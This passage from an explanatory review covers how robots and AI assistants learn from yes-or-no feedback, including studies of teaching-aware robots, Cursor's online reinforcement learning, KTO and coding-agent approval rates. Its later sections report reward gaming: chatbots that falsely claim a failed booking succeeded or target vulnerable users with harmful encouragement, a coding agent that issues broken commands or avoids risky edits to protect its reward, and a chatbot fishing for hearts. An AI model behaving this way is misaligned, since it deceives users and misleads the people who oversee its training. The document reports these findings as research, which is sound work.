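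A teaching-aware robot infers the right shape. It reasons that a person who wanted an L would have put the block on top, because that would have left no doubt, so a person who puts it at the side must want the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best joint strategy. This matters because the full game is usually too hard for a robot to solve while it works.

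They argue that the extra control is valuable even if the robot's model of people is wrong. This is true for people who know how to use it, but literal people who want an L start at the side half the time, and the teaching-aware robot then builds the wrong shape. If a quarter of people want the second shape and everyone is literal, the literal robot succeeds 75% of the time and the teaching-aware one 62.5%. If everyone teaches, the figures are 75% and 100%. The teaching-aware robot succeeds more often once more than a third of people teach, a much lower threshold than in the grass example.

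The literal robot's 75% also comes from satisfying everyone who wants an L and nobody who wants the other shape, which makes it less attractive. If a mistake is serious, a designer might reasonably accept more errors overall in return for a robot that people can steer.

### Strict teachers and yes-or-no answers

People had many ways to communicate through demonstrations and block-building moves, but accept-or-reject feedback gives them only two. Teaching may then just mean being stricter, as it seemed to when people trained an AI to split money. A made-up example shows that this strictness can reverse Milli and Dragan's result.

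Suppose a person is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. Literal people accept any plan worth 5 or more to them. People who are teaching accept only plans worth 8 or more, because they don't want the robot to learn that a mediocre plan is good enough. The robot can propose one of two plans.

| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 6 | Accepts under both goals: 0 bits | Accepts only under A: 1 bit |
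| Second | 6 | 4 | Accepts only under A: 1 bit | Rejects under both goals: 0 bits |

Whichever plan the robot proposes, the response would fully reveal the goal of one kind of person but give no information about the goal of the other kind. A literal robot would choose the second plan. If the person is a teacher whose goal is A, they reject it, and the robot concludes with certainty that their goal is B.

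In this comparison of the pairings, the robot gets 1 point for acting on the right goal, 0 for acting on the wrong one and 0.9 for asking the person directly before acting. If its model rules out an answer, the robot treats the answer as a slip and learns nothing from it. The average payoffs are as follows.

| Person | Robot | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching-aware | 1 | 0.9 |
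| Teaching | Literal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.9 | 1 |
| Literal | Teaching-aware | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the first plan, the payoffs are in the order that Milli and Dragan proved, and the literal robot's mistake reduces the payoff less than the teaching-aware robot's. With the second plan, it reduces the payoff more, because the literal robot is now the one that is certain when it shouldn't be, while the teaching-aware robot correctly treats a "no" as uninformative and asks.

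The example keeps two of the theorem's premises. The person and the robot share a payoff, which is higher when the robot finds the right goal, and each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The second plan violates the premise behind step 2 of the proof, that a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. With a literal robot, the teacher gets 0.5 and the literal person gets 1.

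Someone who knew exactly how the literal robot worked wouldn't make this mistake. If their goal was A, they would accept the second plan, because accepting it would reveal their goal. But a person who raises their standards may not be working out what the robot will infer. They may think the robot is learning which plans are good enough rather than which goal they have. The people who trained an AI with their answers to offers of money also didn't seem to work out what it would conclude.

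The premise of Milli and Dragan's theorem seems reasonable for demonstrations, since a standard learner did better with people who were trying to teach. It seems doubtful for accept-or-reject feedback, so the theorem is not a good reason to take every yes and no literally.

A robot could instead allow for both literal people and people who are teaching, as a learner can when it infers a trainer's strategy from the answers. If it considers the two equally likely, a "no" to the second plan raises the probability of B to 67% rather than 100%, and the robot will still ask before acting. But Milli and Dragan's mixture model didn't help with the tile demonstrations, so this approach would need testing with real people.

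The robot could also look for a plan that both kinds of person would answer in the same way. If a third plan is worth 9 under A and 3 under B, everyone accepts it under A and rejects it under B. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it has would learn a full bit from the answer to this plan, but only 0.31 bits from the answer to either of the other two. The plan would be very poor for people with goal B, so the robot should ask for a verdict on a preview before it carries the plan out. Such a plan may not exist if the two goals are so similar that anything good for one is nearly as good for the other.

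## Robots that show people what they have learned so far

Someone can know that a robot is learning from their answers without knowing what it has learned. Suppose a person rejects two cups of unsweetened tea to get sugar. The robot may have inferred that they want sugar or that they want coffee. Unless it shows them which, they can't tell whether to start accepting tea again or keep rejecting it.

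*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that uses its questions to show people what it has learned. For each question, the robot shows two plans, and the person picks one or answers "I don't know".

### What a question gives away

Suppose the arm is putting away dishes and has learned to stack them, but doesn't know how high above the table to carry them. A robot that chooses questions for information alone, as INQUIRE does when it ignores effort, might show one plan that carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another that carries them high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the person may think it hasn't learned to stack them either.

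Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it would do if left alone. They describe the robot's belief by two numbers for each feature of a plan. The first, μ, is the average value of the feature across the plans that the robot thinks might be best, and the second, σ, is how much the value varies between those plans. They calculate the same two numbers, μ_Q and σ_Q, for the plans in a question. The person then judges how likely a robot with a given belief would be to ask that question:

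P(question | belief) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

The double bars give the distance between the two sets of numbers, so a question seems more likely the more closely it matches the belief. Applying Bayes' rule to the robot's last few questions gives the person's estimate of what the robot has learned.

For example, let 0 be a perfect stack and 1 a dish left far away. A person initially thinks the robot is equally likely to have learned to stack (μ = 0, σ = 0) or to still be unsure (μ = 0.5, σ = 0.3). If three questions in a row each show one plan that stacks the dishes and one that leaves them far away, the person's probability that the robot has learned to stack falls to 20%. If both plans stack the dishes in all three questions, the probability rises to 73%.

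The robot picks the question with the highest value of

expected information about the goal + λ × P(the robot's actual belief | its recent questions)

The first term is the usual measure of how informative a question is. The second is the probability the person assigns to the robot's actual belief, and λ sets its weight. With the dishes, a good compromise is to show one plan that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to the stack. The heights differ less than before, but both plans show that the robot knows where the dishes go.

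As the robot learns more, the first term shrinks towards zero because there is less left to find out. Habibian and colleagues prove that the robot's questions therefore come to show the person what it has learned, if the person's goal stays fixed and their answers are consistent with it.

### The preference the robot couldn't learn

Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people can infer a robot's beliefs from its questions. In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned. They correctly identified which preferences it was sure about and which it wasn't. In simulations, people learned no more about the robot's beliefs from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random questions, and the robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. Questions chosen with the combined score worked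 well for both the people and the robot. But the simulated people followed the formula above, so the simulations couldn't show whether real people do.

Two studies with a real robot arm compared choosing questions by the combined score with choosing them by information alone. In the first, ten people answered eight questions for each of three tasks. They rated the robot's final behaviour about equally under both methods, but found the questions chosen by the combined score easier to answer and more revealing.

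In the second study, ten other people taught the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers had secretly prevented the robot from learning about the cup. After 12 combined questions, people recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. When the robot had chosen its questions only to gain information, the same people gave middling ratings to all three preferences, including the two it had learned.

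The participants also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the combined questions, but they answered all 12 of the purely informative ones without deciding that the robot was ready. Ten people is a small sample, but halving the number of questions is a large practical benefit.

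### Showing a belief with a single plan

The formula doesn't directly apply to a robot that proposes one plan and waits for a yes or no. A single plan has no spread, so σ_Q is always zero and the robot always looks certain. The robot could instead calculate the spread over its last few proposals. If it brought milky tea every day but added sugar only on some days, it would show that it is sure about the tea and milk and unsure about the sugar. It would need several proposals to show this. In the simulations, people who remembered only the latest question didn't get a better picture of the robot's learning as the questions went on, but people who remembered three did.

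The person's strictness determines whether a single proposal can be both informative and revealing. Suppose the drink-making robot has learned that someone wants milky tea, and thinks it equally likely that they want sugar or don't. A strict person accepts only exactly the drink they want, while an easy-going one accepts any drink with two of the three features right. If neither person makes mistakes, the robot can expect to learn the following.

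| Proposal | Strict person | Easy-going person |
|---|---|---|
| Milky tea with sugar | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Milky coffee with sugar | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With a strict person, learning doesn't conflict with bringing the right drink, because a deliberately wrong drink is certain to be rejected and the robot learns nothing from it. But an easy-going person, who accepts a drink if at least two features are right, will accept milky tea with or without sugar. To find out about the sugar, the robot has to bring milky coffee instead, which the person will accept only if the sugar is right.

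This question is misleading in the same way as the unstacked dishes. The person may think the robot still doesn't know about the tea and, to teach it, reject a cup they would otherwise have accepted. The robot would then wrongly conclude that the person doesn't want sugar. It could avoid this by explaining why it has brought coffee or by asking about the sugar directly.

### Telling a teacher what somebody else has taught

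The people in these studies could only choose between the plans they were shown. Knowing what the robot has learned is more useful to someone who can make up their own examples. A yes-or-no question chosen by the robot gives it at most one bit of information on average. A teacher who knows the goal can pick an example that rules out much more than half of the remaining possibilities, but a teacher who doesn't know which possibilities remain may pick one that tells the robot nothing new.

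This is likely to happen when several people teach the same robot. *Synchronizing Beliefs with Second-Order Theory-of-Mind in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studied a robot that starts each person's turn by showing something it has learned. The robot displays two arrangements of objects and marks the one it rates higher. For example, if the cup is to the right of the plate only in the marked arrangement, the robot has learned that the cup belongs there.

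The robot can choose its statement in two ways. A general statement summarises the robot's average belief. A targeted one corrects whatever the teacher is most wrong about, so the robot needs a model of what the teacher thinks the robot knows. In simulations with 20 weights to learn, a robot choosing its own questions needed about 32 rounds to get close to the goal. Teachers who always knew exactly what the robot had learned needed 16 rounds, and teachers who knew only what they had taught it themselves needed 22. Targeted statements reduced the 22 rounds to about 19, while general ones didn't help.

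They then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person took turns with a second teacher, a program whose examples were hidden behind a screen. Everyone taught for eight rounds under each of three conditions: no statements, general statements and targeted statements. Before teaching, participants had to put each statement into their own words by completing the sentence "The robot believes ...", or answer "not sure".

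The robot ended up closer to the true goal with targeted statements than with no statements (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations) or with general ones (0.24). Both effects are small. An effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would do better with targeted statements than with none.

The hidden teacher contributed half of the examples, so Mirenzi and Admoni also measured how much the robot improved during people's own turns. It improved by 0.24 standard deviations more with targeted statements than with none, but by only 0.07 more with targeted statements than with general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the statements improved people's teaching, but it is less clear that they have to be targeted.

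The researchers also asked people after each turn how much the robot had learned about each object, but they don't report whether the statements made these estimates more accurate. People may have taught better because the statements helped them understand the robot better, as intended. They may also have got ideas for good examples from the statements, which had the same form as the examples they were making.

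### When people don't know what a signal means

A robot can also show its best guess while the person is teaching. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had 87 people teach a character on a screen to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. When a person picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted, and then the person showed it the right one.

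The benefit of seeing a learner's guesses depended on whether the learner started with a bias. Some learners started with a strong bias towards the closest bin. Seeing their wrong guesses led people to show more of the outer objects, and these learners did better as a result. For learners that started without a bias, seeing the guesses didn't improve learning but did give people a more accurate idea of what the learner had learned.

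Other learners couldn't perceive shape, so they could never learn the second rule. When people could see these learners' guesses, they gave more examples, and the learners ended up sorting slightly worse. But people were much less likely to overestimate the learners, which matters because someone who overestimates a robot may put it to work on a task it can't do.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the moving character with a real robot that turned its head towards the bin. They didn't tell the 17 participants what the gaze meant, and only nine worked it out. Others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. The nine who understood showed more of the outer objects and taught the robot better than they had without the gaze, but the other eight didn't improve.

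Everyone taught without the gaze first, so practice could have helped in the second round. This is less likely because the other eight people did not improve, though those who worked out the gaze may also have been better at learning from practice. Either way, a designer would do well to explain the gaze to users.

People can misjudge what a robot has learned even when they watch it move. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 12 people corrected a robot arm as it assembled a chair. When they could see only its movements, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They never made this mistake when a screen marked where the robot planned to reach and how uncertain it was, or when a headset marked the places and a wristband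 squeezed whenever the robot was uncertain. With either setup, the robot also learned more accurately and people trusted it more.

### A display changes what the feedback means

If people respond to what a robot shows them, the robot needs a different model of how they answer. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues studied people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object while the robot tried to guess which object they wanted. In some trials, a screen showed the probability the robot assigned to each object. People steered less when they could see these probabilities, both in an online survey of 25 people and in an experiment with ten people and a real arm.

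This makes sense, because someone who can see that the robot has guessed correctly can let go. If they keep steering, the guess is probably wrong. Hoegerman and colleagues built this into the robot's model of the person. Without a display, they assume that people try to keep this cost low:

change in distance to the goal + effort

With a display, the effort is multiplied by the probability the robot shows for the person's goal. The penalty for effort is then large when the robot is right and small when it is wrong.

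Suppose a fork and a spoon lie side by side, and the screen shows a 70% chance that the person wants the fork and a 30% chance that they want the spoon. The person pushes the joystick towards both. Without a display, the push wouldn't favour either object, so the fork would stay at 70%. With the display, the fork falls to 61%, because someone who wanted it would have had less reason to push. This figure assumes that the push, the distance it covers and the person's reliability, β, all count as 1.

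In a second study, 12 people did three kitchen tasks with the arm. They steered significantly less when the robot used the new model than when it had only the display. The new method also let the robot take over gradually once people let go, which may account for some of the improvement.

The same reasoning should apply to accept-or-reject feedback, although Hoegerman and colleagues didn't test it. If a robot shows that it is 90% sure about the sugar and the person still rejects the tea to make a point about sugar, that rejection is stronger evidence than the same rejection from someone who couldn't see what the robot believed.

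### Does giving feedback lower trust?

Asking people for feedback also draws their attention to a system's mistakes. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 90 images to 153 people. A system had supposedly marked all the human faces in these images, and everyone judged whether each image was marked correctly. One group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and was told that the system would learn from these corrections. In reality, the researchers had prepared all the results in advance.

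The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the session. People who saw it improve were more convinced that it was using their corrections properly than people who saw no change, but they didn't trust it significantly more. The researchers suspect that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember.

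The comparison group also gave accept-or-reject feedback, so the experiment doesn't support the title's suggestion that any request for feedback reduces trust. Either having to make corrections or believing that the system was learning seemed to lower trust, but the experiment couldn't separate the two.

In a follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some people made corrections and others only judged the images. Half of each group heard that the system was learning from them. Hearing this made no significant difference to their trust or to how accurate they thought the system was. The Tetris experiment had also found no clear effect of knowing about the learning, though it measured people's feedback rather than their opinions.

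The researchers also ran two experiments with text. A system decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group of people only reviewed its decisions, a second corrected them, and a third also chose better words.

| Experiment | People | Lower perceived accuracy with more detailed feedback? | Lower trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
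| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Yes | Yes |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Texts in a fixed order | 144 | No | No |
| Texts in varying orders | 94 | No | No |

In the 2026 experiment with faces, the only significant difference was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse. The stronger claim in the abstract is that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 data, so the experiment wasn't an independent replication.

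Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results for faces and texts differed because of the kind of task. A face is either in the box or not, so every correction is a reminder of an obvious mistake, but which words matter most is partly opinion, so changing the selection may feel more like shaping the system. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly, and the text system also gave reasons for its decisions, which the face system didn't.

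In all three 2026 experiments, the system was right 80% of the time throughout, but people thought it became less accurate with faces and more accurate with texts, whatever feedback they gave.

These results are fairly reassuring about robots that ask only for a yes or no, since people lost trust when they had to fix mistakes as well as point them out. But everyone in the experiments had to evaluate the system's output in some way, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted it more if they had just used it. The systems also never showed people what they had supposedly learned, so we don't yet know whether a display like the chair-building robot's would make up for any trust lost through corrections.

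## Coding assistants trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Honeycutt and colleagues told people that a system was learning from their corrections when it wasn't, but some coding assistants do learn from their users' answers. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these accepts and rejects. A suggestion may be only a small edit, so accepting one is more like approving a single step than a whole plan. But the feedback comes from real users, and there is a lot of it, since the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

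### When a suggestion is worth showing

Bad suggestions distract people, and a programmer's next step is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Finished code is a poor source of examples for this. GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, tried training a model on pull requests (changes that programmers submit for review). It found that they had almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone.

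Cursor's method gives the model a number, the reward, for everything it does. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. To use a different cut-off, t, a designer could set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Jackson and colleagues say the real reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

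The training uses a policy gradient, a standard method for making rewarded actions more likely. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and each answer then changes its weights:

change in weights ∝ reward × gradient of log P(suggestion | code)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make this suggestion more likely in this situation. An accept moves the weights in that direction, and a reject moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. In this simple version, showing nothing doesn't move the weights, but the assistant becomes more likely to show nothing when rejections make the alternatives less likely.

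The formula is correct only if the suggestions came from the model being trained. After an update, the old answers are about suggestions that the new model might not make, so Cursor has to release the new model to users and collect new answers. In September 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75. So the improvement may have come mostly from leaving out unwanted suggestions, rather than from finding more that people wanted.

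### Raising acceptance without inferring a goal

Unlike the table-setting robot, which kept a probability for each rule its teacher might have in mind, Cursor's model keeps no explicit estimate of what a programmer wants. It also has no separate estimate of the chance that a suggestion will be accepted, though Jackson and colleagues presume the model represents that chance somewhere internally. GitHub Copilot came closer to having a separate estimate. According to Jackson and colleagues' post, a researcher found in 2022 that Copilot scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score predicted acceptance.

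Not modelling goals is practical, because nobody could list everything a programmer might want. It also avoids the need for an answer model, which might be wrong. The disadvantage is that training rewards whatever most people accept in a given situation.

Suppose 70% of programmers want short error messages and 30% want detailed ones, and nothing in the code shows which kind a programmer wants. The model gets the most reward by always suggesting the short message. A system that inferred goals would start with the same suggestion but could then change it for a particular person. If people accept or reject against their own preference 10% of the time, one rejection of the short message raises the probability that this person wants detailed ones from 30% to 79%. Cursor's model may be able to pick up the preference from code the person has already written, so the gap between the two systems could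 be smaller.

The system also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open project, modelled on Cursor's, that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. A programmer who spends 11 seconds checking a good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. Not pressing Tab in time, like the dog trainers' silence, could mean several things, but the project records it the same way for everyone.

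### Code that is accepted and then deleted

Suppose a programmer needs a function that reads dates from a file. The assistant suggests one that looks right, so the programmer accepts it and the model receives a reward of 0.75. An hour later, the programmer deletes the function after finding that it confuses days with months, but training on the reward has still made the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

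Acceptance is weak evidence about the goal when errors are hard to spot. Suppose half of such suggestions do what the programmer wants, and programmers accept 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, an accept raises the probability that the code is good from 50% to only 60%. If good code survives until the next day 90% of the time and bad code 20% of the time, accepted code that survives has an 87% chance of being good, and accepted code that is deleted has a 16% chance. Deletion isn't conclusive because the programmer may have dropped the feature.

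GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, reports that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. With the rewards in Cursor's example, a closing bracket that people accept 90% of the time would get an average reward of 0.65, while a 300-character function that they accept 40% of the time would get only 0.15, even though the function could save far more work.

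GitHub therefore began to count the characters that people accept and keep. If half of the accepted functions survive, the function counts for 60 characters on average and the bracket for less than one. GitHub's newer model produced 20% more accepted and retained characters and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. An early version of the training produced overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

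### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbots collect similar feedback when users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Until 2024, the leading methods for training language models on human feedback needed pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one labeled. Users seldom provide such pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *KTO* that labeling single responses "desirable" or "undesirable" can be enough.

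KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each response, it calculates

r = log(chance of the response now / chance before training)

and compares this with a reference point z, which measures how far the model's responses have shifted overall. Training then tries to increase

- σ(β × (r − z)) for a desirable response
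- σ(β × (z − r)) for an undesirable one

where σ is the logistic curve and β sets its steepness. The curve has the same shape as the answer model for the drinks, but its job is different. It scores how well the language model has adapted to a label, and it doesn't estimate what a person wants or how likely they are to accept.

The curve's shape also limits the influence of surprising labels. The curve is about 14 times as steep at the reference point as where β × (r − z) is 4 or −4. If the model has become much more likely to give a response and someone then marks it undesirable, the label has little effect on KTO training. This helps if the person pressed the wrong button, but the label may also reflect a real preference that is hard to learn.

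KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of responses, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on a set of math problems from 40 to 53.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues took most of their labels from existing pairs, labeling the better response desirable and the other undesirable. The results therefore show that a model can learn from single labels, but not that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users are good labels. Later researchers changed the reference point to make training more stable, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) addresses adapting a model to individual users.

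Meta has trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that real users attach to Meta AI's messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, counting every message without one as a negative example, and then rewarded the chatbot for responses that the model predicted were likely to get a heart. They combined this with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

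In a live test, the version with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with a smaller weight received 9.7% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both weighted versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Too much weight on hearts could also lead the chatbot to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used hearts to close a conversation warmly, so such lines were a good way to get one, though they had little to do with what the person had asked for.

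The gap between what users approve of and what they need can be more serious. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly used KTO to train chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else. Language models played all the users, so the results show that this training can produce such behaviour but not how often it would with real people.

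### From edits to whole tasks

In March 2026, Cursor extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In live comparisons that tracked what happened after users accepted an edit, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

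Composer still found ways to get a better reward without doing better work. The company discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A robot inferring a goal might ask the same questions, but because the answers would help it infer the goal.

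Cursor argues that this kind of gaming is harder to hide in real use, since users who need working code will complain. It also says that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward captures what users want, but the difficulty is ensuring that it does. The company caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours between answers, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Such feedback would be much closer to the verdicts on the table-setting robot.

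### How often people approve an agent's plan

Some agents, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can present a plan for approval before they start. In manual mode, Claude Code also asks permission for individual actions, such as running a command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these permission requests. By August, the approval rate reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%, but users rejected 39% of plans.

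These acceptance rates limit how much a system could learn from each answer. At a rate of p, the limit is H(p), the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, and any mistakes lower it.

| What people judged | Approved | Most information per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, March 2026 | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Single actions, August 2026 | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Plans, August 2026 | 61% | 0.96 bits |

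At these rates, a system could learn as much from one answer about a plan as from five answers about single actions. Approval is more doubtful for some actions than for others, but knowing which ones doesn't raise the limit on the average information per answer. Most of the information comes from refusals, although they are rare. When people approve 97% of requests, an approval can supply at most 0.04 bits and a refusal up to 5.

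Careless approval reduces the information further. Suppose users wouldn't want 15% of the requested actions, but read only one request in five. They refuse the unwanted actions they read about and approve everything else, so they approve 97% of requests. Each response then provides an average of only 0.09 bits of information about whether the user wanted the action. An approval lowers the probability that the action was unwanted from 15% to 12%, so a learner that assumed users wanted every action they approved would be wrong about 12% of those actions.

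A study commissioned by Anthropic gives some evidence of careless approval. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, they were asked, among other permission requests, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

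The 39% also needs careful interpretation. Someone may reject a plan because it is wrong, or because it is nearly right and they want to add a detail. Unlike the table-setting robot, a coding agent often gets an explanation with a rejection. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains real sessions with coding agents. It separates rejections, where the user refuses or undoes the work, from corrections, which supply missing information or a new direction, and from reports that something is broken. An explanation doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections.

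More experienced users also give fewer answers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who dislike working this way may stop before they reach 750 sessions, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

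For a learner, the same lack of objection can therefore come from a new user who has just approved every step or from an experienced user who isn't watching.

### What users know about the training

On 25 March 2026, GitHub told Copilot users in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train its models on data from people with individual plans, unless they opted out. Business customers are exempt. The listed data include the suggestions people accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub doesn't say in the announcement how accepting a suggestion will affect the model. In the music experiment, this kind of detail changed how people rated songs.

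Many other products give users less information about feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features, such as chatbots and shopping assistants. Thirty-two collected feedback from users, but most didn't indicate what would happen to it. When a product did have a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and in some cases after the product had already sent the vote. A notice this late can't affect the first vote, though it might affect later ones.

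The researchers also designed a feedback form for eBay, which funded the work and employs two of them, and tested it with 13 eBay users. All the users found the form's privacy notice generally clear, though some doubted they would bother with such a notice outside a test. Most felt the same about the collection of feedback after reading the notice as before. The researchers didn't measure whether the notice changed the users' votes.

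They did find that, even for simple features, people disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the response in front of them or to the whole feature. If someone gives a thumbs-down because they dislike the feature, a learner that applies it to one response will be wrong, whether or not the person knows about the training.

None of these companies reports testing whether programmers accept different suggestions when they know that a model will learn from their answers. The effect may be small. One person's answer is a tiny part of Cursor's data, so a programmer who rejected a usable suggestion to teach the model would lose time and barely change the model. Pressing Tab is also quick and habitual, so programmers are unlikely to be thinking about future versions of the model when they do it. But the effect could be larger, since people in the ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI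 that they would never encounter.

GitHub's change of policy could be used to test whether knowing about the training changes how often people accept suggestions. The company could compare acceptance rates before and after 24 April for people with individual plans, and use business customers, whose data it doesn't train on, as a control group. It would have to include the people who opted out, since they care most about the training. If both groups used the same models throughout, a change only among individual users would suggest that the announcement had affected their answers. Many of them probably never read it, so finding no change would be weak evidence about people who know how the training works.
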